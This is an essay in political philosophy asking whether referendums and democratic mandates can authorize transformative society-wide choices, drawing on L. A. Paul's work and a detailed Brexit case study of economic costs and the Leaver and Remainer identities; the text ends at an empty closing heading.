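# Whether referendums and democratic mandates can authorize society-wide transformative choices

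## What would it mean for a vote to authorize a transformative choice?

Democracies put some questions to the whole electorate in a referendum and leave most others to governments, which point to an election win as their mandate. Either route can lead to a decision that remakes the country, such as leaving a political union, replacing a constitution, giving up nuclear power or, in the years ahead, handing most work and many decisions to AI systems. The winning side usually claims that the vote authorized what followed. To authorize something is to give someone the right to do what they would otherwise have no right to do, as a homeowner does when she lets a builder knock down a wall. The homeowner has seen the plans, but some decisions have outcomes that nobody can properly assess in advance. Living with such an outcome also changes what people care about, so the people who judge the result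 no longer think quite as they did when they voted.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave these decisions their current name in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Paul wrote about decisions individuals make, and the idea is easiest to follow in that case.

### Choosing what you cannot picture

Paul's main example is the decision to have a first child. A couple imagines life with and without children, then chooses whichever looks better. Paul (2015) argued in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a choice made this way is not rational, whatever the couple decides.

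The argument starts from the standard account of rational choice. For each act, the chooser lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a value *v* and a probability *p*, and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

She then chooses the act with the highest total. Ordinary people do this roughly, and Paul allows that rough values are good enough. But a prospective parent cannot get even rough values. She most wants to know what having a child will be like for her, and Paul holds that she can learn this only by having one. The model here is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every physical fact about color and still learns something when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

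Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative when it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and *personally* transformative when it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time teaches you something new but doesn't change your priorities. Having a first child does both for most people. A transformative choice is one whose outcome teaches the chooser something she could not have known beforehand and changes what she values. A collective transformative choice is a decision for a whole society that has both effects on many of its members.

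The two effects cause problems for different parts of the sum. If the chooser gains the relevant knowledge only after choosing, they cannot assign the *v*'s beforehand. Decision rules designed for ignorance do not solve this problem. "Maximin", which picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities, but someone still has to rank the outcomes. A guess may turn out right, but Paul's point is that nothing justified it at the time.

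Changing preferences would be a problem even if the chooser knew the value of every outcome. A parent weighs sleep, career and child differently than they did when childless, and the formula doesn't specify whose weights to use. Richard Pettigrew, whose proposal is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. This resembles a social choice problem, where many people with different preferences need one decision. Paul objects that this approach treats your future self as a third party. That objection has much less force for an electorate, since most of the people affected are third parties.

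Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance of what transformative experiences will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, call her argument fallacious. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though no one can describe it. You have reason to look even if you have no idea what looking will be like. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, applies the same thought to parenthood, arguing that people are similar enough for you to learn from those who already have children, and that many would-be parents have helped to raise a sibling or a nephew. Villiger (2024), in the survey article *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than about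 familiar ones.

Paul's reply is mostly about authenticity. A choice based on other people's reports may sometimes be rational, but you have not made it from your own point of view. Paul makes an exception where science can predict the effect very accurately, as it can with heroin.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about parenthood. But their remedy is testimony from people who have already made the choice. A couple can ask many parents, while a country about to do what no comparable country has done has hardly anyone to ask. It is also unclear how much authenticity matters in voting, because Paul sets aside moral and other impersonal reasons, which weigh heavily with many voters. So the narrower claim that carries over from parenthood to voting is that voters may lack the information about value that any rule for choosing needs, and may be choosing by preferences that the result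 will change.

### Four things a vote might supply

Suppose 55% of voters approve some far-reaching change. The result might supply any of the following:

- each person's consent, meaning her own voluntary and adequately informed permission
- authorization of the government to carry out the change
- a duty on citizens to comply with the laws that follow
- evidence that the winning option is the better one

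A vote might permit a government to act, give citizens a duty to obey, or provide evidence about the choice, and it could do one of these without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates a state's liberty to issue and enforce rules from its power to create duties by issuing them. A government might be justified in enforcing a rule that nobody has a duty to obey, and you might have a duty not to obstruct the government without having a duty to do as it directs. Evidence, like a doctor's diagnosis, bears on what you should believe but does not order you to do anything. The word "legitimacy" is often used without making these distinctions. It means the moral standing of a decision or institution to bind people, including those who disagree with it. Most people probably assume that legitimacy brings a duty to obey, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's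 *Political Legitimacy* notes that some philosophers deny this.

When voters cannot know what they are choosing, the most direct effect is that the vote becomes weaker evidence of which option is better. A majority is a good guide to the better option only if individual voters have some grasp of which option is better. The count is still a useful measure of what people want now, but it is little guide to how they will find life under the result. Their consent is also doubtful, because consent requires understanding. Even if the 55% who voted yes did consent, the other 45% voted against the change.

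The duty to comply is easier to defend. Most theorists think that a legitimate authority's directives bind because of their source, not their content. On this view, drivers should keep to a 55 mph limit because the legislature set it, whether or not 55 is the best number. Such a duty does not depend on anyone having foreseen the consequences, but it does have limits. John Locke held that no consent could empower a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

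The duty is less secure on Joseph Raz's theory. Raz thinks an authority normally binds you only if you would act on your own reasons better by following its directives than by relying on your own judgment. A government that understands the choice no better than its voters do cannot easily meet that test. But it can still get everyone to act together, which may be enough to justify a good deal of compliance. Once a country has changed its currency, people have reason to use the new one even if the change was a mistake.

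Whether a vote can authorize a transformative choice depends on where authorization comes from. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that nobody may impose duties on another person without that person's consent, so there is no authorization without consent. Simmons accepts the consequence that existing states, which few people ever consented to, are not legitimate. Functionalists reply that a state may rule without consent where its rule is necessary for some morally urgent end, such as security or basic justice. This is a good defense of courts and police but a weaker defense of an optional transformation, since a country can usually keep its courts and police without one. But Thomas Christiano counts democratic government itself among the urgent ends, and on that view a fair vote might authorize a decision because of how people made it, even if they failed to foresee its consequences.

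Anna Stilz takes a middle position, holding that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their judgments and priorities. This standard is hard to apply to transformative choices because people's priorities may change after the vote. The new institutions may fit the priorities people had when they voted and clash with the ones they hold ten years later, or clash at first and fit later.

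### What valid consent requires

Consent is the most ambitious of the four claims, because it would answer every individual's complaint. Competent adults can consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights. But as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out, they must do so voluntarily and must understand what they are authorizing. A further condition, usually left unstated in a clinic, is that the person who consents is the person treated. Medical ethics has worked out these conditions in the most detail, and a majority vote raises a difficulty for each.

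To obtain informed consent, doctors must disclose the main risks, and many ethicists add that the patient must understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists transformative experiences among the cases where this understanding may be impossible. Some philosophers think consent is still valid if the doctor hid nothing and gave the patient a fair chance to understand. Others think it is valid if the patient knows how poor her understanding is and wants to go ahead anyway.

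Ethicists are debating whether patients can give informed consent to psychedelic-assisted therapy, which can shift their values quickly. According to Villiger, Jacobs doubts that they can, as do Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, while Smith and Sisti think an enhanced consent process would be enough. Suppose Smith and Sisti are right, and a patient can consent without knowing what the drug will do to her. She is gambling with her own life, but a voter who makes the same kind of choice is also gambling with her neighbors' lives. It would remain an open question whether a knowing gamble by some people can count as informed permission from everyone.

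Voluntariness rules out coercion, usually understood as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. The secret ballot is a fair protection against that. It does not guarantee voters a decent alternative, but valid consent may not require one. A very sick patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug can still validly agree to take it. The harder case is someone who voted against the change and must live with it anyway. She can emigrate, but David Hume compared that freedom to that of a man carried onto a ship against his will, who may leave by jumping into a stormy sea. If leaving is that hard, staying may not show that she agreed to anything.

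The capacity a patient needs to consent to medical treatment varies with the treatment, but the capacity a voter needs does not vary with the question on the ballot. Under the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), which its constitutional advisers in the Venice Commission drew up, a state may take away an adult's vote only for mental incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and mental incapacity requires an express court decision. There are good reasons not to examine voters before they vote, but the right to take part in a decision does not establish competence to permit a particular transformative change.

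A vote also differs from medical consent in who gives it. Your neighbors cannot consent to surgery on your behalf, but a majority can commit people who voted against a change and children who could not vote. A transformative choice also commits the voter's future self. Advance directives raise the same problem in medicine, because a healthy person leaves instructions for her care in case she develops dementia. Walsh argues that such directives may carry little moral weight, because the person who signed did not know what the disease would be like or how it would change her preferences. A patient who is still competent can change her mind and stop the treatment, but a voter cannot take back her vote after casting it.

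The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent describes the need for robust consent as a matter of degree, which rises with the risk, the impact and the controversy over values. Governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, and few people object, even though the changes affect how many people die on the roads. A transformative choice is likely to rank high on all three measures, so it is a poor candidate for being made without asking each citizen, even if the clinic is the wrong model for traffic rules.

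### What the ballot asks

How much a vote could authorize also depends on the type of referendum officials put to voters. An advisory referendum leaves the legal decision to parliament or government, and a binding one settles it in law. In an intermediate form, the result obliges the government to bring a draft to parliament. The more binding the vote, the more of the authorization has to come from the voters, because representatives have less left to decide.

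A referendum may put a finished legal text to voters, or only a principle, such as the Council of Europe's example of whether they favor a presidential system of government. In a binding referendum, a yes to a finished text enacts it and largely settles the matter, while a yes to a principle still leaves the law to be drafted and enacted. The Venice Commission concedes that people voting on a principle may find it hard to know the consequences, and wants the authorities to tell them beforehand what will happen after the vote.

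Careful drafting can tell voters the terms of a proposal, which they do not know when they vote only on a principle. But voters who know the terms may still have no idea what life under them will be like, or what they will come to want once they live it. Paul's problem concerns only this second kind of ignorance. Many complaints that voters "didn't know what they were voting for" are about missing terms, and a second document setting out those terms could have met them.

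Most large decisions never reach a referendum. Governments instead claim a mandate for them, meaning the authority that voters supposedly give a government by electing it, whether for a particular policy or for a term of office. Such a mandate is weak permission for any specific change. The Venice Commission holds that a referendum question must not combine proposals with no intrinsic link, because a voter may favor one and oppose another. A general election combines everything in a party's program, along with the candidates and the last government's record. The medical equivalent would be a patient agreeing in advance to whatever the doctor considers appropriate, which bioethicists usually frown on. Voters do delegate most decisions to representatives, and could hardly manage otherwise, but they cannot sign away the right to vote. They might also be unable to delegate a transformative choice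 without knowing what it will be.

A decision that will change how a whole society lives and what its members value seems to need more permission than an ordinary law does, but the same features make that permission harder to give. People who cannot know what they are choosing cannot consent to it in the usual sense, and their votes are poor evidence that it is the better option. If a majority vote still gives the government a right to go ahead and everyone else a duty to go along, that right and duty must rest on something other than what the voters knew. A society cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because keeping things as they are is also an option, and if nobody can put a value on the alternative, nobody can show that the status quo is better.

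## Can a whole society face a transformative choice?

Paul's examples are mostly private choices, such as having a child. Peter Allen's *Transformative experiences in political life* (Journal of Political Philosophy, 2017) applies the idea to politics, including the decision to stand for office. A would-be candidate can predict the long hours, the travel and the meetings with voters, but she can't easily predict how it will feel to vote on matters of life and death, or whether she will still hold her current policy views by the time she wins a seat. Voters can be in a similar position. Someone whose family has always voted Labour may find that voting for another party changes where she feels she belongs.

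Voters can also face a transformative choice as a group, which the philosopher Eric Schliesser calls a "collective transformative experience." Allen suggests that the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union may have been one. People had little idea what leaving would involve until they went through it, and it changed the country's identity in relation to the rest of the world in ways that were unclear beforehand. A few policymakers can also bring about such an experience without a referendum, as when they set climate policy for their citizens and themselves.

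Brexit fits Paul's definition only loosely. Much of what people did not know in 2016 was just the terms of leaving. A country's standing in the world can also change without changing what its citizens care about, and Allen calls this change only "something akin to a personal transformation". If the vote gave people new political identities, as Leavers or Remainers, that would be closer to what Paul had in mind.

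Allen concludes that people facing these choices have to choose uncertainty, and that not knowing what will happen is not a failing. Accepting this might draw in people who stay out of politics because they don't feel qualified. Politicians should also get more flexibility and compassion as they work out their policies.

The argument for compassion is good within limits. It is unfair to blame a minister for an effect that nobody could have foreseen, but a minister who promised voters a particular result can't use that excuse. Flexibility is harder to justify, because the further a government is allowed to depart from what voters approved, the less it can claim that they authorized what it did.

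Allen ends with Paul's suggestion that people make these choices to discover who they will become. That may be a good reason for one person to have a child or move abroad, but when a majority votes for change on the same grounds, it also imposes that change on people who don't want to make the discovery.

### From autocracy to democracy

The blog post *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* applies the idea to a change most readers will favor. Suppose the citizens of an autocracy are deciding whether to adopt democracy. Living in a democracy is arguably unlike anything they have experienced, so if Paul is right, their decision cannot be rational.

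The post offers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is that citizens may have already made decisions democratically in their families, with neighbors or in community groups, and may know they like it. This seems the weakest reply, because a family vote teaches you little about parties, campaigns or living under a government you voted against. A better reply is that people can have reasons to choose democracy that don't depend on what it will feel like. If democracy protects human rights, as Thomas Christiano argues, citizens may owe it to one another, and that duty might outweigh any doubts about the experience.

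Citizens can also look at countries that have already made the change. Paul would probably answer that some people valued the transition and others did not, and that you can't tell which group you will join. According to the post, though, a country should be able to get at least an approximate idea of what to expect by comparing itself with others that started from similar cultural, social and economic conditions.

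The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one cannot take 50% as her own odds. A voter has the same difficulty predicting her own future under democracy. The electorate as a whole has less difficulty, because it can expect 70% of people to be glad of a change without knowing which 70%. It does need comparable countries to base that estimate on, but many countries have become democracies.

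The duty-based reply matters most for authorization. If people are owed democracy, they are entitled to choose it even if they can't foresee life under it. Few other society-wide choices have such a clear claim of justice on one side.

### A society is not a person

Paul describes personal transformation as a change in what it is like to be you, but a country has no single point of view that a choice could change. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) answer that groups can have beliefs, values and preferences in the relevant sense without being conscious as individuals are. A company can adopt a value directly, by endorsing a statement of it, or indirectly, by acting in ways that make sense only if it holds that value. Hiring someone or introducing a new policy may change what the company prefers in ways its members did not anticipate. They extend this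 to whole societies, with open borders as one example, though they grant that a society thinks and acts collectively in a very different sense from a household.

Another reply is that a person may not have a single point of view either, as Pettigrew's proposal to weigh past, present and future selves suggests. In *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, a post for the London School of Economics, Pettigrew compares the self who decides to the head of a university department. The job rotates, and whoever holds it may give some extra weight to their own projects but must also consider their colleagues'.

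These replies extend only half of Paul's problem to countries. A country can have different priorities before and after a choice, but it can't be ignorant of how the result will feel, because only its members will feel anything. It is simpler not to assume a group mind and to look only at what the choice does to the members, but someone then has to weigh a great many different changes against each other.

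Those changes will also be unequal. Closing a country's coal mines may remake a mining town and barely affect a retired couple in the capital. A choice can still be transformative for some people when it isn't for others. Paul accepts this for private choices, where having a first child might not be transformative for someone who has already cared for a much younger sibling. But the inequality creates a problem for authorization, because the couple can vote knowing roughly how they will live afterwards, while the miners cannot, and people like the couple may outvote the miners.

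The electorate itself also changes, as people die, come of age, arrive and leave. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a change. Over the next decade 15 voters leave the electorate, 12 of them opponents, and 15 join, 13 of them supporters. Support is now 70 although nobody has changed their mind, and a pollster could easily mistake this for a transformed public.

The best reply is that replacement produces the same conflict as transformation. Voters with one set of values made the choice and voters with another set judge it, whether or not they are the same people. Philosophers argue over whether a transformed person has in some sense replaced the old one, but part of an electorate is literally replaced. The choice may even affect who the replacements are, since a country that opens or closes its borders partly selects its future voters. But only a change within people is transformation in Paul's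 sense, and researchers have to follow the same voters over time to find it. The newcomers' approval isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, whatever say the newcomers should have had in the original vote.

### The vote or what follows it

The changes discussed so far come from life after the decision. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes these from cases where choosing itself changes the chooser. Mike May, who regained some of his sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness, was transformed by seeing, which came after his choice to have the operation. By contrast, when a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone, her decision may change who she is before she has treated any patients. Some choices change people in both ways.

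One way to classify a referendum is to ask whether it would change voters even if the government never acted on the result. If they would be much the same a few years later, any change would come from the policy. This is probably true of most things referendums decide, such as a new currency or constitution, which change people through years of daily life. But a hard-fought campaign might leave people with new loyalties even if parliament ignored the vote. A referendum is therefore best seen as a mixed case, in which living under the policy usually changes people more than the campaign or vote does.

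A referendum is harder to fit to Chang's fuller account of change by choosing. For Chang, a person changes herself by committing to an option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. A voter can commit to the option she votes for, but she can't commit on behalf of her opponents. If 60 people vote for a change and 40 against, the 60 may have given themselves a reason to make it work. Any reason the other 40 have must come from somewhere else, such as the fairness of the procedure.

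Chang also notes that an event can affect you differently depending on whether you chose it. A violent fistfight might transform someone dragged into it but be routine for a cage fighter. By the same logic, a new constitution may affect its supporters and opponents differently even if it treats them identically.

Chang does not think that change by events poses any special problem for rational choice, because people can usually give an unfamiliar outcome a rough value. A deaf person may not know what hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is like, but she can know that it is better than being skinned alive. This is a fair point against the claim that we know nothing about such outcomes, but few ballots offer options so far apart in value. When reasonable people support both options, rough values may not be precise enough to rank them.

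### Approval that follows whichever option wins

If voters can't rank the options beforehand, one could wait and ask them afterwards. Suppose 100 voters must choose between A and B, where "approving" of an option means preferring it to the other.

| When voters are asked | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 |
| After living under A | 70 | 30 |
| After living under B | 30 | 70 |

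A country of 100 voters chooses A, and ten years later 70 of them approve. If it had chosen B, 70 would have approved of B. Either government could say that experience had proved it right. At least 40 voters (70 + 70 − 100) would approve of whichever option they got.

The approval would be good evidence for A only if it were more likely when A is the better option than when B is. Suppose people simply get used to what they have, so that approval of A would reach 70 either way. Then

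P(70 approve of A | A is better) ÷ P(70 approve of A | B is better) = 1

and the poll should not change anyone's opinion about which option was right. If instead only 45 voters would have approved of B after living under it, the comparison would tell us something. But a country that chooses A never gets to take the poll it would have taken under B.

People seem to adapt in this way, at least to some extent. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, cites evidence that emigrants' values tend to move toward those of their new country. Economists call preferences that adapt like this "endogenous". *Endogenous preferences*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, discusses whether economists can still judge what makes people better off if people's preferences are unstable and adapt.

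The same problem arises for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to remain childless until the government nudges them into adopting. They bond with the child and are glad they were nudged, so the nudge passes the test. It still seems wrong, because the government gave them the values by which they now approve of it.

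Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy either way. They suggest that asking how well people's lives actually go might settle some of these cases, though very different kinds of life may be hard to compare. In the voting example, A and B win equal approval, but people might still be healthier or safer under one of them.

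People can be glad afterwards even about a plainly bad choice. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and would not swap it for another, but that is a poor reason not to wait. People can grow attached to institutions in much the same way, and their attachment does not show that the alternative would have been worse.

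A referendum differs from the adoption nudge because people are asked first, and 60 of them wanted A. If approval is required both before and after the choice, A passes and B fails. But Pettigrew argues that asking at both times doesn't repair the test for nudges, and it can fail for votes too. If most people would end up wishing for the other option whichever one the country chose, neither would pass, and the country would still have to live under one of them.

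Another approach is to add current and expected future preferences together. Sebo and Paul contrast acting only on current preferences with giving equal weight to the ones you expect to have. Current preferences favor A by 60 to 40. With equal weights, A scores 60 + 70 = 130 and B scores 40 + 70 = 110. Because later approval is 70 either way, today's vote decides the result. But if 95 people would come to approve of B, B would win by 135 to 130 even though most voters oppose it now. A government that followed this rule would have a reason to choose whichever option would win over more people, which is close to the problem with the nudge.

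Regret is better evidence than approval, because if most people living under A come to wish they had chosen B, getting used to A can't explain their preference. But as Sebo and Paul point out, hindsight never completely removes the original ignorance, because people learn what their own path is like and still have to imagine the other one.

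## What did the 2016 Brexit vote authorize?

On 23 June 2016, British voters chose whether their country should "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union". Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241 (51.9% to 48.1%). European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016) puts turnout at 72.2%. No member state had decided to leave before, so voters had no other country's experience to learn from.

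The ballot paper did not specify what would replace British membership of the EU. Norway is outside the EU but inside its single market, whose members share rules on goods and services and let each other's citizens live and work in any of them. Turkey has a customs union with the EU, so most manufactured goods cross between them without tariffs, and Turkey charges the EU's tariffs on such goods from elsewhere. Canada has a trade agreement with the EU but is in neither the single market nor a customs union with it. A British government could have sought any of these arrangements and still have left the EU.

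The Irish border made the choice harder. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom and has an open land border with the Republic of Ireland, which was staying in the EU. If the whole UK left both the single market and the customs union, officials would have to check goods somewhere, either at that border or between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. Nobody asked voters which they would accept. The ballot paper didn't set a date either. The government gave formal notice in March 2017, and the UK left on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the single market and customs union until the end of that year.

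### One word for several policies

Suppose 100 voters face three options: Remain, soft Leave and hard Leave. Soft Leave means leaving the EU but staying in the single market and the customs union, and hard Leave means leaving all three.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Remain | Soft Leave | Hard Leave |
| 30 | Hard Leave | Soft Leave | Remain |
| 12 | Soft Leave | Remain | Hard Leave |
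| 10 | Hard Leave | Remain | Soft Leave |

If everyone below the first row votes Leave, hoping for their favorite form of it, Leave wins 52–48. But a majority would choose Remain over either form of Leave. Soft Leave would lose to Remain by 42 (30 + 12) to 58, and hard Leave would lose by 40 (30 + 10) to 60.

The voters in the table need not be confused. The 12 who want a soft exit may think it likely enough to be worth the risk of a hard one, while the 10 who want only a hard exit may think that likely enough to be worth the risk of a soft one. Both groups may be reasonable, but at most one can get the exit it wants. *Brexit isn't working* (Leonard, 2026) describes Brexit as the option onto which unhappy voters "could project their hopes and fears".

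A made-up electorate proves only that this can happen, but the real vote was close enough that a small share of Leave voters could have made the difference. Leave won by 1,269,501 votes. If 634,751 Leave voters, about one in 27, preferred staying to some particular form of leaving, that form would have lost to Remain in a straight vote, provided no Remain voters moved the other way. Some might have, since a person who voted Remain only to avoid a hard exit might have been happy with a soft one. We can't tell from the result alone which forms of Leave would have won.

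Like "leave" in 2016, "rejoin" covers several policies, and support for it can depend heavily on the terms. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner, 2026) reports that in July 2025 YouGov found 54% for rejoining the EU and 32% against. When the pollsters added that Britain might have to join policy areas it used to opt out of, such as the euro, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 45%.

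Heasman (2016), in *3 ways the EU referendum transformed our psychology*, wanted a text box on the ballot paper where people could write what they thought the country should do. Counting 33 million written answers would have been impractical, but voters could have ranked a few stated options.

### Parliament looks for a majority

The government and Parliament had to choose a form of Leave. In February 2017, MPs voted by 498 to 114 for the bill that let the government start the process of leaving. Agreeing on the form was much harder. Theresa May's government negotiated a withdrawal agreement, which the House of Commons rejected three times between January and March 2019.

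MPs then held "indicative votes", which had no legal force, to find out what the House could support. MPs could vote for as many options as they liked. On 27 March they rejected all eight options, including leaving without a deal, which lost by 400 to 160. On 1 April they voted again, this time on four options.

| Option on 1 April 2019 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
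| A referendum on any deal | 280 | 292 |
| Single market membership plus a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
| Powers for Parliament to prevent an exit without a deal, if necessary by canceling Brexit | 191 | 292 |

This resembles the table of 100 voters, but the match is imperfect. MPs voted for or against each option and never chose directly between one and staying in the EU. They also had reasons to vote against options they could have accepted, because those hoping for another referendum or a no-deal exit might get it if every compromise failed. And most MPs had backed Remain in 2016, so the House was a poor sample of the electorate. Still, the votes show that a parliament could accept the principle of leaving by more than four to one and find no majority for a way of doing it.

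Boris Johnson, who replaced May in July 2019, renegotiated the agreement and won a majority of 80 seats that December. His government took Great Britain out of the single market and the customs union and accepted checks on goods crossing the Irish Sea.

### What voters could have known

Before the 2016 vote, the government could have told voters which arrangement with the EU it would seek if Leave won. David Cameron's government wanted to remain and never said, and the Leave campaigners were not a government and couldn't commit one. No one could have offered voters a finished agreement, because the EU refused to negotiate before it received formal notice.

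Other information was available but competed with false claims. The Leave campaign said that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, which ignored the money that came back. In the comments under Verfassungsblog's *Sovereign and misinformed* (2016), a reader notes that the *Guardian* had corrected the figure a month before the vote, and the post's author, Paolo Sandro, replies that far more people read the *Sun*. Sandro also mentions the claim that Britain could keep its access to the single market without free movement for EU workers. Voters who believed these claims were simply misinformed, and better information could have helped them.

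The economic effects are the best test of what experts could foresee, because economists published so many forecasts before the vote. The International Monetary Fund surveyed these forecasts in 2016 and found an average long-run loss of about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with staying in the European Union. Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) describes long-term forecasts of lost productivity ranging from 1.8% to 10%. The larger figures come from models in which trade barriers do most harm to big, productive companies.

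Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated the actual loss in two ways. They first compared growth in GDP per person in the UK with that in 33 other advanced economies, which had grown at roughly the same pace before the referendum. By early 2025 the UK had fallen behind by 6% to 10%, depending on how the countries were weighted, with an average of 8% across five weighting methods. The choice of weights matters a good deal. One method, which picks the mix of countries that best matches the UK's record before 2016, gave 61% of the weight to the United States, which grew fast afterwards.

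Their second method uses records from about 7,000 British firms and asks whether those with closer ties to the EU did worse after the vote:

Yᵢₜ = β(Eᵢ × Postₜ) + fᵢ + mₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is an outcome such as employment growth at firm *i* in year *t*. Eᵢ is the firm's exposure to the EU before the referendum, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over six measures such as exports, imports and migrant staff. Postₜ is 0 before the vote and 1 after it. The terms fᵢ and mₜ remove lasting differences between firms and shocks that hit every firm in the same year, and eᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed after the vote at exposed firms than at others. Employment at a firm with the average exposure of 0.1 grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than it otherwise would have. Together, the effects on employment, investment and productivity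 amount to a loss of about 6% of GDP by 2023/24.

Both methods have critics. Think Scotland's *Three reasons why you should never trust a doppelganger* (2026) objects that Brexit is not the only thing to have happened since 2016, and notes that the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, got estimates from 4.3% to 10.4% by changing how it chose the comparison countries. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that Brexit may have done some harm but thinks 8% is far too high. The criticism is stronger against the comparison of countries, which can confuse the effects of Brexit with those of the pandemic, energy prices and an American boom. It is harder to see why any of those would have hurt British firms in proportion to their old ties with the EU, and Bloom and colleagues also controlled for how badly each firm said the pandemic had hit it. But the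 firm-level method assumes that firms with no EU ties lost nothing, which probably makes its estimate too low. A loss of around 6% seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The average forecast of Brexit's economic cost was about right, or somewhat too optimistic. In *Brexit's slow‑burn hit to the UK economy*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues put the loss at 4–6% by 2021, close to what economists had predicted, and found that it then kept growing. They think one reason is that leaving took so long, which kept firms uncertain and discouraged investment. If so, the ballot paper's failure to define "leave" added to the loss, since much of the delay came from arguing over what it should mean.

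A voter in 2016 could therefore have had a decent estimate of Brexit's economic cost, but not all Leave voters knowingly accepted it. Some thought other things mattered more. The sociologist Craig Calhoun, in an interview with Gultasli in *Ten Years on with Brexit*, recalls that warnings about damage to the City of London, the financial district, changed few minds because many people didn't care about the City. But a survey that Kellner cites found that in 2017, 57% of Leave voters expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. Those voters hadn't decided to bear a loss, because they didn't expect one.

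### Leavers and Remainers

Hardly anyone predicted the change in the voters. At the 2015 general election, fewer than 10% of people named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country, and "Leaver" and "Remainer" were not yet political labels. The original referendum question asked only whether the UK should remain a member, with "Yes" and "No" as answers. In September 2015, the Electoral Commission recommended "Remain" and "Leave" instead to make the question clearer.

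Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020), in *Divided by the Vote*, studied what happened to those labels. They used their own surveys and experiments and the British Election Study, which surveyed about 30,000 people in each of nine waves from April 2016 to March 2019. In September 2017 they asked 3,326 people whether they thought of themselves as a Leaver, a Remainer or neither. Three quarters chose a side, about as many as identified with a political party. Brexit identities were also at least as stable as party ones. Between July 2016 and June 2017, 87% of the Election Study's panel gave the same answer about Brexit and 81% gave the same answer about party.

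The labels affected how people treated one another. Only 45% of Leavers and 30% of Remainers said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. In one experiment, about 1,600 people chose between pairs of imaginary candidates to run the BBC, whose age, career, politics and other details varied at random. Labour supporters who were Remainers picked a candidate who had backed Leave less than 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if Brexit made no difference. A similar experiment tested whether the same bias affected people's choice of lodger.

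Brexit identity also seems to have affected how people saw the facts. In January 2018, respondents rated the economy's performance over the previous year from 1 to 5. Leavers rated it 0.73 points higher than Remainers with the same party loyalty, a bigger gap than the 0.58 points between Conservatives and Labour supporters with the same Brexit identity. This makes later approval of Brexit even harder to interpret, because people judged the result partly by which side they were on.

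This comes closer to transformation in Paul's sense than a change in the country's standing abroad does, but the evidence has gaps. The Election Study first included its question in April 2016, when the campaign was already getting going, and about as many people picked a side then as later. Asking which side people felt "closer to" also pushed them toward an answer. Age and education already divided the two camps before the camps had names. The referendum most likely turned existing differences into loyalties, which is a real change in what people care about, though a smaller one than acquiring new core values.

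Leave and Remain identities were in place years before Britain left the EU, so they came from the campaign, the vote and the long argument afterwards, not from life outside the EU. The referendum would therefore probably have changed voters even if the government had ignored the result. Voters could not have learned from a leaflet in 2016 how much they would come to mind a son or daughter marrying someone from the other side.

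Hobolt (2026) reports in *Ten years on from the referendum, Britain is still divided by Brexit* that almost two thirds of voters still call themselves Leavers or Remainers. New polling by the European Council on Foreign Relations, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, suggests that these labels have become a weaker guide to what people want from Europe. Both could be true, since people often keep a party loyalty long after they stop agreeing with the party.

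### Changed minds and a changed electorate

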